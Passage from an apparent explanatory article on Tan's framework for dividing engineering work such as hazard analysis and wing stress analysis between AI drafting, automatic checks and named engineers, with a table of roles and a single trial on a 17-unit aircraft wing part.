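| Calculate the flow from agreed inputs | Engineers keep the existing calculation tool | No AI output replaces the tool's result |
| Fill in a form with a reason for each event on a fixed list | The assistant drafts, and a program rejects any form with a blank | Every event has a reason, which may be a bad one |
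| Look for causes that the list lacks | An engineer decides, using the assistant's suggestions as labelled advice | A named engineer made the decision |
| Write the summary | The assistant drafts, and an engineer accepts or revises it | A named engineer accepted the text |
| Accept the remaining risk | People do this without AI | No AI output contributed |

In the sixth arrangement, the team automatically accepts AI output when its score passes a threshold they have tested on many similar cases. This would suit a stream of routine records better than one plant's hazard analysis, which has few comparable cases and no agreed set of correct answers.

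According to Tan, an authorised engineer's signature guarantees that somebody with the right authority released the document, but not that the document is correct. An automatic check covers only the part of the requirement that somebody has managed to write down. For example, a program can confirm that every event on a fixed list has an entry, but not that the list contains every credible event.

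Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI wrote the program that generated the part's geometry, and it passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but the calculation divides the part into small pieces, and Tan had required evidence that using smaller pieces would not change the result. That evidence was insufficient, so the stress criteria did not pass automatically and went to an engineer for judgement. This was a single trial, run by Tan, who created the framework and does not claim that it saves time or makes structures safer.
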